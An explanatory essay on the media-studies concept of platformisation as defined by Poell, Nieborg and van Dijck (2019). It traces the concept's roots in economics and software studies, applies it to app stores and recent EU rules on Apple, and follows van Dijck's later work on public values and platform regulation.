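# "Platformisation" as defined by Thomas Poell, David Nieborg and José van Dijck (2019)

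## What is a platform, and where did the word "platformisation" come from?

"Platformisation" is a term from media studies for the process by which digital platforms such as Facebook, Uber and Amazon reshape economic sectors and everyday life. Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck (2019) proposed a definition in *Platformisation*, a short article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*. They wanted one because economists, companies and media scholars meant different things by "platform", and researchers who studied platformisation as a process had each looked at a different part of it.

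The term "platformisation" draws on two older meanings of "platform". In business studies, a platform is a market with several sides, and in computing, it is a system that other people can program.

### A market with several sides

The best-known statement of the business meaning comes from two French economists, Rochet and Tirole (2003). *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* uses the game console as one of its main examples. Players buy a console only if there are games for it, and developers write games only for consoles that many players own or soon will, so the console maker must attract both groups at once. The player is an end-user, someone who uses a platform's services. The game developer is a complementor, a third party that offers products or services through the platform. Payment cards have the same structure, with cardholders on one side and shops on the other. If the console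 maker also lets advertisers reach the players, the market has three sides. The general term for such an arrangement is a multi-sided market.

Pricing makes these markets unusual. In the simplest version of Rochet and Tirole's model, the number of sales equals the number of willing buyers multiplied by the number of willing sellers, so the platform has to consider how it divides its charges between them. As an invented example, suppose a console maker collects 6 euros in total on each sale of a game. With no fees, ten players would buy and ten developers would sell. Each euro charged to players puts off two of them, while each euro charged to developers puts off one. If each side pays 3 euros, 4 players and 7 developers remain, which allows 28 sales. If players pay 1 euro and developers pay 5, the total charge is the same, but 8 players and 5 developers remain, which allows 40 sales. In *Two-Sided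 Markets*, Rochet and Tirole (2005) later defined a market as two-sided when the structure of prices matters as well as their level.

Companies have settled on very different pricing structures. Sony, Sega and Nintendo treated the console as a loss leader and earned their money from developers, through royalties on each game and fees for development kits. Microsoft did roughly the opposite with Windows. It charged users and, as far as Rochet and Tirole could tell, neither made nor lost much on developers. Rochet and Tirole called their case studies "casual empiricism" and left proper statistical tests to others.

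The pricing is based on network effects, which make a platform more valuable to its users as more people join. The effect is direct when users benefit from others joining their own side. For example, 5 users of a messaging service can form 10 pairs, while 10 users can form 45, so doubling the membership more than quadruples the possible conversations. The gain in value is smaller than this because nobody wants to talk to everyone. The effect is indirect when growth on one side benefits the other, as when more players make a console more attractive to developers.

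### A system that others can program

The computing meaning is narrower. Gillespie (2010), in *The politics of ‘platforms’*, describes a platform in this sense as an infrastructure, such as an operating system or a mobile phone environment, that supports the design and use of applications. Application programming interfaces (APIs) and software development kits (SDKs) make this possible. An API lets outside software exchange data with the platform, and an SDK provides tools for building software that runs on the platform or connects to it. After Facebook published its API in 2007, for example, outside developers could write small programs for users to add to their profiles.

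Some engineers wanted to limit the word to this sense. In a 2007 blog post that Gillespie quotes, the software engineer Marc Andreessen advised readers to ask of any supposed platform, "can it be programmed?" If not, he wrote, it was not a platform. He reckoned more than 80% of the people using the word did not know what it meant.

The two meanings depend on each other in practice. According to Rochet and Tirole, a key reason Sony's PlayStation beat its rivals from Sega and Nintendo in the 1990s was that its development kit was easier to use and much cheaper than theirs. The better tools attracted developers, whose games attracted players. For the same reason, Poell and colleagues argue that researchers need both perspectives. They define platforms as programmable digital infrastructures that enable and shape interactions between end-users and complementors by systematically collecting, processing,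 circulating and making money from data. The emphasis on data comes from software studies, a field of media research that examines how software and its architecture shape what people do with it.

This history focuses heavily on American companies. But in *Platform*, Helmond and van der Vlist cite the media historian Marc Steinberg, who found that the word was already prominent in Japanese business writing in the mid-1990s, when the country's mobile internet was developing.

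### What companies gained from the word

In the mid-2000s, internet companies began to call themselves platforms in a looser sense that required no programming. Google bought YouTube in October 2006 for $1.65 billion, and the press release called the site a "media platform". A few months later, YouTube changed its standard description of itself for the press to say that it also offered a "distribution platform for original content creators and advertisers large and small".

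Gillespie asked why the word was so attractive. He sorted the 15 uses in the *Oxford English Dictionary* into four groups: computational, architectural (a train platform), figurative (a basis for further achievement) and political (first the stage on which a candidate stood, later the candidate's programme). Most of these suggest a raised, level surface open to anyone who wants to stand on it, and therefore neutral about what people do there.

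That suggestion helped YouTube with several audiences. Ordinary users heard an offer to speak without the gatekeepers of television, advertisers heard an offer of a place to sell, and film and music companies could see a new way to distribute their work. It also had a legal benefit with lawmakers, because American copyright law limits the liability of online services that act as neutral distributors and do not know of specific violations, and a "platform" sounds like a neutral distributor. The media company Viacom, which was suing YouTube over copyright at the time, typically called YouTube a "distributor" in its court papers.

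Gillespie objected that YouTube had been making choices all along. It had announced that it would use algorithms to push sexually suggestive videos down its "Most Viewed" lists, and it had given copyright owners a tool for finding their material automatically. Around the start of 2009, Warner Music Group used that tool to send thousands of takedown notices, some against amateurs who merely had a Warner song playing in the background. Much like a broadcaster, YouTube was deciding what the public got to see, and the word "platform" made those decisions harder to notice.

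Most of Gillespie's sources are press releases, company blogs and speeches, which are good evidence of how companies used the word but weaker evidence that the word itself changed any law or court decision. Still, in *The Platform Metaphor, Revisited* (2017), he observed that users, the press and regulators had all accepted the broad sense, which by then also covered services for rides, apartments and casual labour. He added that the image of an empty stage hides the large amount of human work behind these services, including that of the people who remove prohibited content.

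### Helmond and the platformisation of the web

Media scholars trace the concept of platformisation to Anne Helmond, who developed it at the University of Amsterdam and published it in 2015. Ballon (2009) had already used the word in *The Platformisation of the European Mobile Industry*, where he argued that "platformisation" was decisively affecting the structure of mobile communications and compared mobile platforms by their gatekeeper roles. It is therefore more accurate to credit Helmond with coining the term as media scholars use it, for a change in how the web works.

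Helmond's article *The Platformization of the Web* (2015) and her dissertation, *The Web as Platform* (2015), start from Facebook and similar sites. These began as social network sites, where people kept profiles and contacted friends, and turned into platforms. *The Web as Platform* names three technical preconditions for this change. The data format XML separated content from its presentation, so that other software could reuse the content. Widgets packaged content and functions into small blocks that a site owner could paste into a page. APIs gave outside software structured access to a site's database. Together they let a website operate beyond its own pages and exchange data with other sites in both directions.

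In Helmond's account of platformisation, platforms spread their features across the rest of the web, and data from the rest of the web flows back to them in a form they can use. She calls these simultaneous processes the "double logic" of platformisation.

Facebook's Like button shows how this works. When a newspaper adds a few lines of Facebook's code to its article pages, a Like button appears beside each article, and a Facebook feature is running on a site that Facebook does not own. Each time a reader clicks the button, the click is recorded in Facebook's database. In Helmond's phrase, the newspaper has made its article "platform ready", so Facebook can count, store and analyse reactions to it in the same way as reactions to a post on Facebook itself. Helmond calls such channels "data pours", because they format the data for the platform as well as carrying it. Facebook can thus collect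 in one place data produced across thousands of sites.

This also changed what counted as a sign of value online. Helmond and the sociologist Carolin Gerlitz argue in a joint chapter that the web's currency shifted from the link to the like. While links belong to the web as a whole, a like has meaning only inside the system of the company that issues it. Links changed too, as services such as Twitter replaced the addresses users shared with their own shortened versions so they could capture data about each link.

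To support the argument with historical data, Helmond and Esther Weltevrede used copies in the Internet Archive to reconstruct the network of Dutch blogs for each year from 1999 to 2009. As social media grew, bloggers stopped linking mainly to one another and connected increasingly to social media platforms. Because the study counts links and covers only Dutch blogs, it supports the first half of the double logic (the spread of platform features) better than the second. For the flow of data back to the platforms, Helmond relied on other work, such as mapping social buttons across websites and following shortened links through their redirections.

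Her main example has since disappeared. In *Platform Evolution*, a post on Meta's blog for developers, Le and Lin (2025) announced that the company would discontinue the Like and Comment buttons for outside websites on 10 February 2026. Meta's technical documentation, *Like Button for the Web*, says the buttons would become invisible elements of zero by zero pixels, and gives declining use as a reason. The concept has dated less than the example. Helmond had already noted in 2015 that social media use was moving from the web to mobile apps, and suggested that researchers study the platformisation of apps next.

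The ending "-isation" changed the object of study. Helmond and van der Vlist write that it draws attention to a process that unfolds over time and treats the platform as a general model that can spread from one sector to another. They also warn that talk of platformisation puts the largest companies at the centre and can obscure the app developers and business partners who do much of the building.

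Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck knew Helmond's work at first hand. Helmond shared an office with Poell, and in her dissertation's acknowledgements she thanks him, along with Nieborg for his feedback and van Dijck for career advice. Van Dijck also sat on the dissertation's examining committee.

### When platforms become infrastructure

Helmond's account concerns the web. Plantin and colleagues (2018), whose work Poell and colleagues summarise, extended the idea to infrastructure in general, meaning the systems a society routinely depends on, such as railways, telephone networks and electricity. They describe change in two directions.

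In one direction, infrastructures become platforms. Governments, or monopolies close to them, used to provide many basic services. Digital technology then allowed private companies to offer cheaper, more dynamic and more competitive alternatives. Plantin and colleagues describe the downside as "a transfer of wealth and responsibility to private enterprises".

Platforms also become infrastructures. A company that starts with one service can grow until so many people and businesses rely on it that it resembles a utility. Plantin and colleagues compare the largest platform companies to the railway, telephone and electricity monopolies of the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. A bug at Facebook in February 2013, the first illustration in Helmond's dissertation, gives a sense of this dependence. Websites with no other tie to Facebook had connected themselves to it, and the bug sent their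 visitors to a Facebook error page.

The comparison with utilities is limited because a platform company can rebuild its product from one month to the next, while a railway runs on fixed track. Nieborg and Helmond later accounted for this by treating Facebook as a "data infrastructure" that supports a changing set of apps, including Messenger and Instagram. Each app brings in its own advertisers, developers and other complementors, which extends Facebook's reach.

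### What these accounts left out

Helmond approaches platformisation mainly through technology, as do Plantin and colleagues. Helmond also connects the buttons and APIs to an economic model in which platforms profit from outside data. But studying data channels does not explain how a platform divides its charges between end-users and complementors, or why a few companies end up with most of the market. Business scholars had studied those questions, usually to learn how a company could gain an advantage.

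Early work on "platformisation" also left out the platforms' own rules. A company that runs a platform decides which outside software to admit and on what terms, and what its algorithms make visible. Gillespie had shown in 2010 how much such decisions mattered at YouTube. Critical political economists had written about platform companies' power over workers and whole countries, but most of them did not use the word "platformisation".

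Poell and colleagues found that the largest omission was culture. Software studies, business studies and political economy all treated platforms as institutions, and none analysed how platforms change what people do, or how people's habits change platforms in return. Researchers in cultural studies had examined this. Brooke Erin Duffy, for example, studied the new occupations of bloggers and vloggers, and found that they tend to reproduce old gender hierarchies in which women's work is unrecognised or underpaid. Because this research also mostly did not use the term "platformisation", Poell and colleagues wrote a definition that covers cultural practices as well as infrastructures, markets and rules.

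## How does the 2019 article define platformisation, and how is the definition applied?

*Internet Policy Review* published the article on 29 November 2019. It is 13 pages long, and the last four are references. It appeared in a special section on concepts of the digital society, put together by Christian Katzenbach and Thomas Christian Bächle of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin. Platformisation was one of the first five concepts in the section.

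In *Defining concepts of the digital society*, their introduction to the section, Katzenbach and Bächle (2019) complained that researchers, companies and policymakers kept coining catchy terms, and asked which ones had analytic value and described something new. Axel Bruns, in his article on the "filter bubble", found little evidence that filter bubbles exist. Platformisation was better received, although the editors noted that it had become a household term for complicated phenomena that people could also describe differently.

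### What the article takes from each tradition

Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck assembled their definition from four fields of research.

Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck took the idea of infrastructure from software studies, the field of Helmond and of Plantin and colleagues. Researchers in this field study APIs and SDKs because these tools tie outside companies to a platform.

Poell and colleagues took the idea of multi-sided markets from business studies. They write that this business model "invariably" concentrates capital and power in a small group of companies. "Invariably" is too strong, because the network effects that push in that direction weaken when people use several platforms at once. For example, a shop that accepts four kinds of payment card helps keep four card companies in business.

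The article uses critical political economy as a "counterweight" to business studies. Scholars in this tradition write about labour exploitation, surveillance and imperialism. Trebor Scholz argues that "wage theft is a feature, not a bug" of platforms, meaning that underpaying workers is part of how the business works. Dal Yong Jin uses the term "platform imperialism" to argue that the growth of companies such as Facebook and Google continues American imperialism. The article cites these claims without testing them, and takes from them an emphasis on unequal power between the company that runs a platform and everyone who depends on it.

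The definition takes practices and imaginations from cultural studies, and the article's main example of them is the labour of people who make content for platforms. Researchers have several names for this work. "Hope labor" is unpaid or badly paid work that people do because it might lead to a job. "Aspirational labor", Duffy's term, is similar, but the goal is to be paid for doing what one loves. "Relational labor" is the continuous work of maintaining a relationship with an audience. For example, a beauty blogger who posts every day for two years without pay because she expects sponsors to notice her has organised both her working day and her idea of a career around a platform.

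### The definition

The first half of the definition describes platformisation as "the penetration of the infrastructures, economic processes, and governmental frameworks of platforms" into economic sectors and other areas of life. The second half adds "the reorganisation of cultural practices and imaginations around platforms".

The terms are abstract, so it helps to apply them to a restaurant that joins a food delivery app:

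- **Infrastructures** are the technical systems for software and data. The restaurant now receives its orders through the app, and the app's operator records what each customer buys.
- **Economic processes** are the workings of a multi-sided market. The operator brings together diners, restaurants and couriers, and decides what each of them pays or earns.
- **Governmental frameworks** are the platform's own rules. The operator ranks the restaurants, writes the contract and can suspend anyone who breaks it. "Governmental" does not refer to states here.
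- **Cultural practices** are what people habitually do. Diners order in more often, and the cook drops dishes that travel badly.
- **Imaginations** are people's ideas of what is possible or normal. The article does not define this term, but a cook who plans a restaurant with no dining room would be an example.

Poell and colleagues took the term "penetration" from Helmond, who used it for the spread of platform features into the web. They widened it to cover the spread of markets and rules, as well as technology, into journalism, transport, entertainment, education, finance and health care.

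Poell and colleagues hold that platforms and people influence each other. People adjust to platforms that move into a sector, and what people do also changes a platform's infrastructure, market and rules. The wording of the definition suggests only the first kind of influence. The second is explained in the surrounding text, so someone who quotes only the definition will miss it.

### The app-store example

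To apply the definition, Poell and colleagues split its first half into three "institutional dimensions": data infrastructures, markets and governance. They then discuss Apple's and Google's app stores under each heading.

Data infrastructures develop through datafication, which turns previously unquantified activities into data. People traditionally download desktop programs from many places, whereas an app store puts distribution in one place. Because Apple controls which apps reach the iPhone, it also indirectly controls which data those apps collect and for what purpose.

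HealthKit, Apple's system for health data on the iPhone and Apple Watch, gives Apple more direct influence. Apple's *HealthKit* documentation still describes it as "a central repository for health and fitness data", the phrase Poell and colleagues quoted in 2019. With the user's permission, one app can save a step count to the repository and another can use it in a contest between friends. Both apps must use the same definition of a step count, so Apple defines the data types. Apple's *Data types* explains that a developer selects a type by calling its identifier. Poell and colleagues conclude that developers who use HealthKit accept Apple's view of what counts as health data. They add that the standard matters only because so many developers use it.

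There is also some evidence that outside companies and users can influence the standard, although Apple decides what goes into it. The slides for Apple's *What's new in HealthKit* (2015), a talk for developers, list existing hardware, existing software, and feedback from customers and developers under the heading "Adding Data Types". The types shown include Nike Fuel, an activity score that Nike created for its own products.

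The markets dimension concerns how platforms rearrange economic relations. App stores connect end-users with developers, and two companies set the terms for nearly all of this trade. According to Poell and colleagues, neither company earned most of its revenue from apps, so both could keep the barrier to entry low. As a result, millions of apps competed for attention, while users tended to stick to about 40, a figure the article takes from a 2017 report by the measurement company Comscore. According to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, the store has 2,172,472 apps. If people's habits have not changed much since 2017, a typical user would use about one in every 54,000 of them. New developers therefore depend heavily on advertising and on being featured by the store.

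Governance covers the rules that platforms impose through interfaces, algorithms and contracts. Google frequently changes how its Play Store ranks apps, and developers cannot see how the ranking works. Apple reviews apps before admitting them, and Poell and colleagues note that it has a history of removing apps unexpectedly. They argue that researchers should study all these instruments together, because hidden algorithms had received much more attention than the rest.

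In 2025 Apple reviewed 9,100,620 app submissions and rejected 2,093,244, or about 23%. Developers can correct an app and resubmit it, so these figures count submissions rather than separate apps. A 2019 EU regulation has made the review process slightly more open by requiring online intermediaries to run a complaints system for business users and report on it. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* records 48 complaints for the year to July 2025, all about restricted apps or closed accounts. The low number could mean that developers were satisfied, or equally that they did not know about the system or expected nothing from it.

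### How the dimensions affect one another

The main claim of the article is that these dimensions are connected. In the app-store example, the connections run roughly as follows:

1. Low barriers to entry fill the store with apps (markets).
2. Developers in a crowded store collect data about their users, so that they can keep them longer and earn more from each one (data infrastructures).
3. The operator decides which of these data developers may have, and uses its own data to rank the apps (governance).
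4. The ranking affects which apps people find, and therefore which developers make money (markets again).

Users and developers also take part in this process. People's habit of sticking to a few apps makes competition harsher. Operators respond with stricter policies and new filters when people spread disinformation or hate speech, and they change the rules to win advertisers back when many leave. But Poell and colleagues see this negotiation as unequal, describing operators as "fully in charge" of a platform's technical and economic development.

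All of this is plausible, but the example illustrates the connections without testing them. Poell and colleagues do not follow a particular app or rule change through the whole sequence, so they cannot show how strong each connection is.

### Is Apple's store still the only route to the iPhone?

The article describes the App Store as "the only sanctioned way" for users to get outside software on Apple's mobile devices. This was a fair description for ordinary users in 2019, but by late 2026 it was no longer true everywhere. Apple's *About alternative app distribution* lists the European Union, Japan and Brazil as the places where people can install apps from other stores. To do so, users must have an account registered in one of these places and be physically there. In the EU they can also download apps directly from a developer's website.

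The EU came first. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes special duties on the largest platform companies, which it calls "gatekeepers". Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) traces the dispute that followed:

- **September 2023:** The European Commission designated Apple as a gatekeeper.
- **January 2024:** Apple announced that it would allow other app stores and payment systems in the EU. It also introduced a fee of €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million, for apps on its new terms.
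- **April 2025:** The Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could direct customers to offers elsewhere.
- **August 2026:** Apple announced a single set of terms for all developers in the EU, to apply from 1 October.

Apple also went to court over its designation as a gatekeeper for the App Store and its iPhone operating system, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Euronews' *Apple loses challenge over EU app store rules* (2026) reports that Apple lost in July 2026.

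Other countries have followed with rules of their own. Apple opened iOS to rival app stores in Japan in December 2025, but without allowing app downloads from websites (MacRumors, 2025, *Japan App Store Gets Alternative Marketplaces, Third-Party Payments and More*). It did the same in Brazil in June 2026, after a settlement with the competition authority (Stan, 2026, *Apple opens iOS to rival app stores in Brazil*). In October 2026 an Australian court ordered similar changes, most of them due on 1 March 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Apple ordered to open iOS to rival app stores in Australia*. Apple has said it will appeal.

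Apple keeps a good deal of control even where other stores exist. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* describes notarisation, a procedure for every app, wherever people get it. The developer submits the app to Apple, which uses automated checks and human reviewers to look for malware, fraud and serious faults. Apple then encrypts and signs the app. During installation, the phone checks that nobody has altered the app and that it came from an approved store or website. If Apple later finds known malware in an app, it can stop the app from opening. Anyone who wants to run a store also needs Apple's authorisation. However, Apple has given up some control over content, since other stores can offer apps that the App Store bans, such as pornographic ones.

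Apple still earns money from these sales. Under the terms that Apple (2026) announced, its standard share of a €100 digital purchase is €26 if the customer pays through Apple's own system. It is €20 if the app uses another payment system, €15 if the app links to a website, and €5 if the app came from outside the App Store. The €5 share replaces a fee for each installation. The developer of a free app with 3 million first annual installations would have owed €1 million under the old fee. Under the new terms, the developer owes nothing unless the app sells digital goods, and it would have to sell €20 million of them for the developer to owe the same amount.

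New rules do not guarantee new competitors. The software company MacPaw launched a store called Setapp Mobile in September 2024 and closed it in February 2026. *Closing Setapp Mobile Marketplace* (2026) quotes the company as blaming "still-evolving and complex business terms". It is too early to tell whether the simpler terms of October 2026 will help the next store.

These changes have made the article's sentence more outdated than its framework. Separating the three dimensions makes it easier to see that they did not change equally. In the EU, developers gained other ways to get apps onto the iPhone, while Apple kept its technical review and a share of the sales. Looking only at the number of app stores would overstate how much Apple has given up.

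The framework deals less well with states. The definition leaves them out, although Poell and colleagues mention that platforms clash with local rules and want public institutions to regulate platformisation democratically. In the EU, public officials have now helped to write a platform's rules. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability*, a legal commentary, criticises the Commission for settling the 2026 terms with Apple in private, leaving other companies with no say and no formal decision to challenge in court. It is hard to call Apple "fully in charge" of terms made this way.

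### Are the four traditions compatible?

Poell and colleagues argue that their four traditions are "not mutually exclusive", because the changes each one studies are closely connected in practice. The app-store example gives this some support, since a researcher who ignored prices, data or review rules would misunderstand how Apple's store works.

Scholars in the four traditions did not develop a shared idea of platformisation themselves. Most political economists and cultural studies scholars do not use the word, and Poell and colleagues say that they "infer" an understanding of it from the direction of each field's research. Scholz was writing about wages and Jin about American power. Reading their work as accounts of one process is an interpretation that some of these scholars might reject.

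Scholars can also agree on what to study and disagree about the explanation. For example, an economist in the tradition of Rochet and Tirole might see Apple's 26% commission as one part of a price structure that keeps both users and developers on the platform. On this view, a regulator that forces the commission down should expect Apple to raise another price, perhaps that of phones or developer accounts. A critical political economist might see the commission as money that Apple can take because developers have no alternative. In that case, a lower commission would mostly move income from Apple to developers. Both scholars could accept the 2019 definition in full and still disagree about the commission, but data on prices and developers' incomes before and after October 2026 might help settle the argument.

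Poell and colleagues also favour some of these views over others. They take the vocabulary of multi-sided markets from business studies, but their judgement that those markets are "structured by fundamentally unequal power relations" comes largely from political economy. The definition therefore works better as a list of things to examine together than as a theory that combines four others.

### What the article leaves open

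The definition gives no measure of how far platformisation has gone. Suppose taxi drivers get half of their rides through an app but otherwise work as they always have. A newspaper gets only a tenth of its readers from social media, but its editors choose stories with those readers in mind. The taxi trade has changed more as a market, and the newspaper has changed more in its practices. The definition doesn't establish which is more platformised, or whether a sector must change in every dimension to count. On the iPhone, new app stores in the EU could likewise mean less platformisation, because Apple's store has lost its monopoly, or more, because more companies now run platforms on top of Apple's.

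Poell and colleagues call the article an "outline" of a research programme. They write that the main task ahead is to find out how institutional changes and cultural practices affect each other, since most studies looked at only one of the two. They also acknowledge that they cover only a small part of cultural studies, which includes extensive work on sexuality, self-presentation and visual culture.

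The limit that Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck stress most is geographical. They describe platformisation as driven mainly by American companies and say that they "cannot do justice to the many global variations". Their most prominent exception is China, where Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent grew up with strong state support and oversight. Katzenbach and Bächle likewise acknowledged that the special section as a whole offered mostly Western perspectives, and invited other scholars to write replies.

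## How did the term spread, and what part did van Dijck play?

José van Dijck, listed third on the 2019 article, contributed mainly by helping to widen the concept of "platformisation" from the web to society as a whole and by bringing it into European debates about regulation. She did not coin the term.

### Who contributed what

Anne Helmond published the term in its media-studies sense in 2015, the year van Dijck sat on her doctoral examining committee. In *The platform as pizza*, van Dijck (2017) wrote that Helmond "launched the term" for a technical transformation of the web. She added that she, Poell and the Dutch media scholar Martijn de Waal had since broadened it to connect economic, social and political perspectives. This makes Helmond's account sound more narrowly technical than it was, since she had already linked Like buttons and APIs to how platforms make money. But van Dijck,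 Poell and de Waal did broaden the term beyond Helmond's study of how the web works, by asking what happens to schools, hospitals and newspapers that come to depend on platforms.

The order of names on the 2019 article does not show who wrote which part, and the three authors took turns as first author. Van Dijck was first author of an article on regulation in June 2019, Nieborg of *Analyzing Platform Power*, a conference paper about app stores, in October, and Poell of the article that defines platformisation in November. The projects also overlapped, as Poell and colleagues submitted the definition article on 15 April 2019, about eleven weeks before the article on regulation came out.

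Van Dijck was already the most cited of the three, which may lead readers to give her too much of the credit. A page from mid-2020 or later on ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers, lists 11,098 citations for van Dijck, 4,276 for Poell and 1,668 for Nieborg. The page is for *Plataformização* (2020), the Portuguese translation of the article, but the totals cover everything each of them had written.

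### *The Platform Society* and public values

By November 2016, van Dijck was arguing that people increasingly live in a "platform society", according to *The power of platforms* (2016), a post on the blog of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute (HIIG) in Berlin. The following year the blog published Gillespie's essay on the platform metaphor, in which he suggested looking for other metaphors. Van Dijck replied with her pizza essay.

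Van Dijck wanted an image to counter the idea of a level surface open to everyone. In her comparison, the pizza's crust stands for "infrastructural" services, such as search engines, app stores, cloud computing and log-in systems. Five American companies own many of these: Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft. The toppings are "sectoral" platforms, which each serve one area of life. Airbnb, for example, arranges places to stay, but it used Google's maps and checked the identity of hosts and guests through Facebook and Google accounts. Netflix ran on Amazon's cloud. Cooks around the world can choose their own toppings, but the crust is already biased towards privately owned data, personalisation and turning things into goods for sale. Van Dijck admitted one important flaw in the image, which is that it did little to show how much power the crust's owners have over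 everyone else.

The distinction between infrastructural and sectoral services also appears in *The Platform Society* (2018), which she wrote with Poell and de Waal. They identified some seventy infrastructural services and argued that platforms form an ecosystem, a network that operates through shared mechanisms. These mechanisms include datafication and commodification, which turns activities and data into things that companies can trade. They traced these mechanisms through sectors such as news, health care and education. In newsrooms, for instance, editors use data from social media to decide what to cover and how to distribute it.

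The book's subtitle is *Public Values in a Connective World*. Public values are, roughly, the standards that a democratic society expects its institutions, public or private, to meet. Van Dijck (2021), in *Governing Trust in European Platform Societies*, lists privacy, security, tolerance, fairness, equality and autonomy among them. She writes that public values never prevailed over commercial ones in capitalist societies, but that platformisation and datafication threaten them in new ways.

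Google, for example, sells schools Chromebook laptops that come with its own search and email services and software for tracking pupils' performance. A school could compare only prices and features, but one that also considers public values will ask who can use the data about its pupils and whether it could switch to another supplier later. Listing the values does not settle such questions, because the values can conflict. Monitoring pupils' messages for threats might improve security but would reduce privacy.

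Poell has since argued that education, health care and news need publicly funded platforms under public control, though he acknowledges that this is difficult. Public alternatives to commercial video calls exist, for example, but universities hold seminars on Zoom because the alternatives lack the money and technical support to work as well for large numbers of people.

### Why the authors thought competition law was not enough

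In *Reframing platform power*, van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell (2019) applied these ideas to regulation. The article appeared in *Internet Policy Review*, in a special issue that van Dijck edited with the media scholar Bernhard Rieder. The same journal published the definition five months later.

Its main examples are two of the European Commission's decisions against Google. In the first, the Commission punished Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results. In the other, in July 2018, it fined Google €4.3 billion for making phone manufacturers pre-install its apps. In both cases the Commission looked at whether a single company had harmed consumers and competitors. Van Dijck and colleagues welcomed the Commission's activity but thought its approach missed much of the power platforms have, and they proposed three changes.

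Van Dijck and colleagues first wanted regulators to consider citizens' wellbeing as well as consumer welfare. Consumer welfare usually means fair prices, access and choice, which are poor guides when a service is free and users provide data instead of money. People also use the same company's services in several roles, and someone who searches for shoes in the morning may look for election news in the afternoon. Van Dijck and colleagues ask whether the company should be able to use a profile based on the shopping to target political advertisements.

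They also argued that regulators should examine the whole ecosystem of platforms, because companies that compete in one area often cooperate in another. Google owned shares in Uber, yet it removed Uber's service from Google Maps so that the app could attract customers from Uber's competitors. In December 2018, the *New York Times* revealed that Facebook had for years given selected companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Spotify, access to private user profiles. Regulators who investigated only Facebook's market share could easily miss this.

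Finally, they wanted regulators to treat some platforms as infrastructure for society. Google handled about 90% of searches in Europe, so many businesses depended on it to be found. One option would be to let Google Search remain a near-monopoly but build a "firewall" around it. Google would have to keep search separate from its other businesses, and an independent body would check how it ranks results and uses data. Van Dijck and colleagues thought this might be less drastic than breaking up the company.

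Some people think the existing approach is adequate. The competition scholar Nicolas Petit, whom van Dijck and colleagues cite, argues that the large technology companies compete vigorously, which keeps digital markets healthy. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended pre-installed apps by saying that they improve phones for users and help outside developers innovate. Van Dijck and colleagues reply that competition between a few giants still leaves those giants in control of access to the ecosystem. This is a stronger reply to Petit than to Pichai, because a phone with fewer pre-installed apps could be less convenient.

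The proposal also lacks a clear test for what counts as infrastructure. Van Dijck and colleagues say that a service becomes infrastructural through its role among other services, and point to signs such as Google's share of searches. They do not say how large a share or how much dependence is enough to qualify. They also do not design legal instruments, which they describe as beyond their scope and expertise.

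### The platformisation tree

Van Dijck developed the idea of an ecosystem further on her own in *Seeing the forest for the trees* (2021), where she compares platformisation to a tree. The article first appeared online in July 2020, and a Portuguese translation, *Ver a Floresta por suas Árvores*, followed in 2022.

She was looking for an alternative to the "stack", a common image of platforms as layers piled on top of each other. In her view, researchers who use it tend either to separate platforms from the infrastructure around them or to assume companies' interests are separate from those of states. The stack can also hide how much more some layers matter than others. Poell is more favourable to the stack because it shows markets inside other markets, as when Apple's App Store distributes Facebook's app, which is itself a market for advertisers.

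Van Dijck's tree has three main parts:

- The roots are the basic digital infrastructure, including cables, satellites, data centres, microchips and the protocols that direct internet traffic.
- The trunk consists of intermediary platforms, such as search engines, social networks, app stores, and services for payment, messaging and logging in.
- The branches are sectors, such as health, education, news, finance and transport, with all the apps and platforms that serve them.

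Devices and cloud computing sit where the roots turn into the trunk. Data feeds the tree, as air and water feed a real one.

The trunk matters most to van Dijck's argument because nearly everything that passes between the roots and the branches goes through it. The five large American companies dominate it, and states and non-profit organisations are almost absent. No single service there is essential for everything people do online, but together they are very hard to avoid.

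Van Dijck uses the tree to explain three processes that concentrate power. In vertical integration, one company operates at several levels. Google, for example, has invested billions of dollars in data centres and undersea cables (roots), runs a search engine and an app store (trunk), and supplies software to schools (branches). Infrastructuralisation, which Plantin and colleagues had already described, occurs when other services come to depend on a platform as they would on a utility. In cross-sectorisation, a company expands from one branch to others, as Google did when it moved from search into health, retail and education. This can let the company use data or customers gained in one sector to enter another.

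The processes can reinforce each other, and different authorities may each see only part of the result. Suppose a company with a dominant search engine buys a maker of fitness trackers. A competition authority might find plenty of other trackers on the market, and a privacy authority might find that users had consented to the use of their data. Neither finding would show how much the purchase strengthens a company that already controls part of the trunk.

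Van Dijck criticises European regulation as a patchwork. The EU had separate measures for monopolies, privacy, disinformation and hate speech, although platformisation affects all of these areas. She asks European regulators to adopt common principles based on public values, use her tree model to find the best points to intervene, and promote a greater diversity of platforms. The trunk is an obvious place to start because it has almost no public or non-profit services.

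The tree metaphor is useful for showing dependence, but it leaves out the decisions executives make about which companies to buy and which rules to change. Poell has warned about this kind of biological metaphor because companies act strategically in response to others. The metaphor also does not help a regulator decide what to do when two principles conflict, for example when opening a company's data to competitors would weaken users' privacy.

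Van Dijck also quotes only the first half of the 2019 definition, on infrastructures, economic processes and governmental frameworks, and leaves out the second half, on cultural practices and imaginations. The omission makes sense in an article for regulators, who have more control over companies than over people's habits. But someone who learned the concept from the tree article could think platformisation involves only infrastructure and corporate power. The Portuguese version begins the quotation with "interpenetração" (interpenetration) instead of "penetration", and so suggests more clearly that the influence runs both ways.

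### Translations, new sectors and an "Amsterdam school"

Rafael Grohmann's Portuguese translation of the 2019 article appeared in the journal *Fronteiras – Estudos Midiáticos* in April 2020, less than five months after the original. Its ResearchGate page lists 5 citations and 1,497 reads, excluding citations of the English version. There is also a Danish translation, *Platformisering*. Nieborg, Poell and van Dijck later wrote a longer account for students and researchers, *Platforms and Platformization* (2022), the second chapter of *The SAGE Handbook of the Digital Media Economy*.

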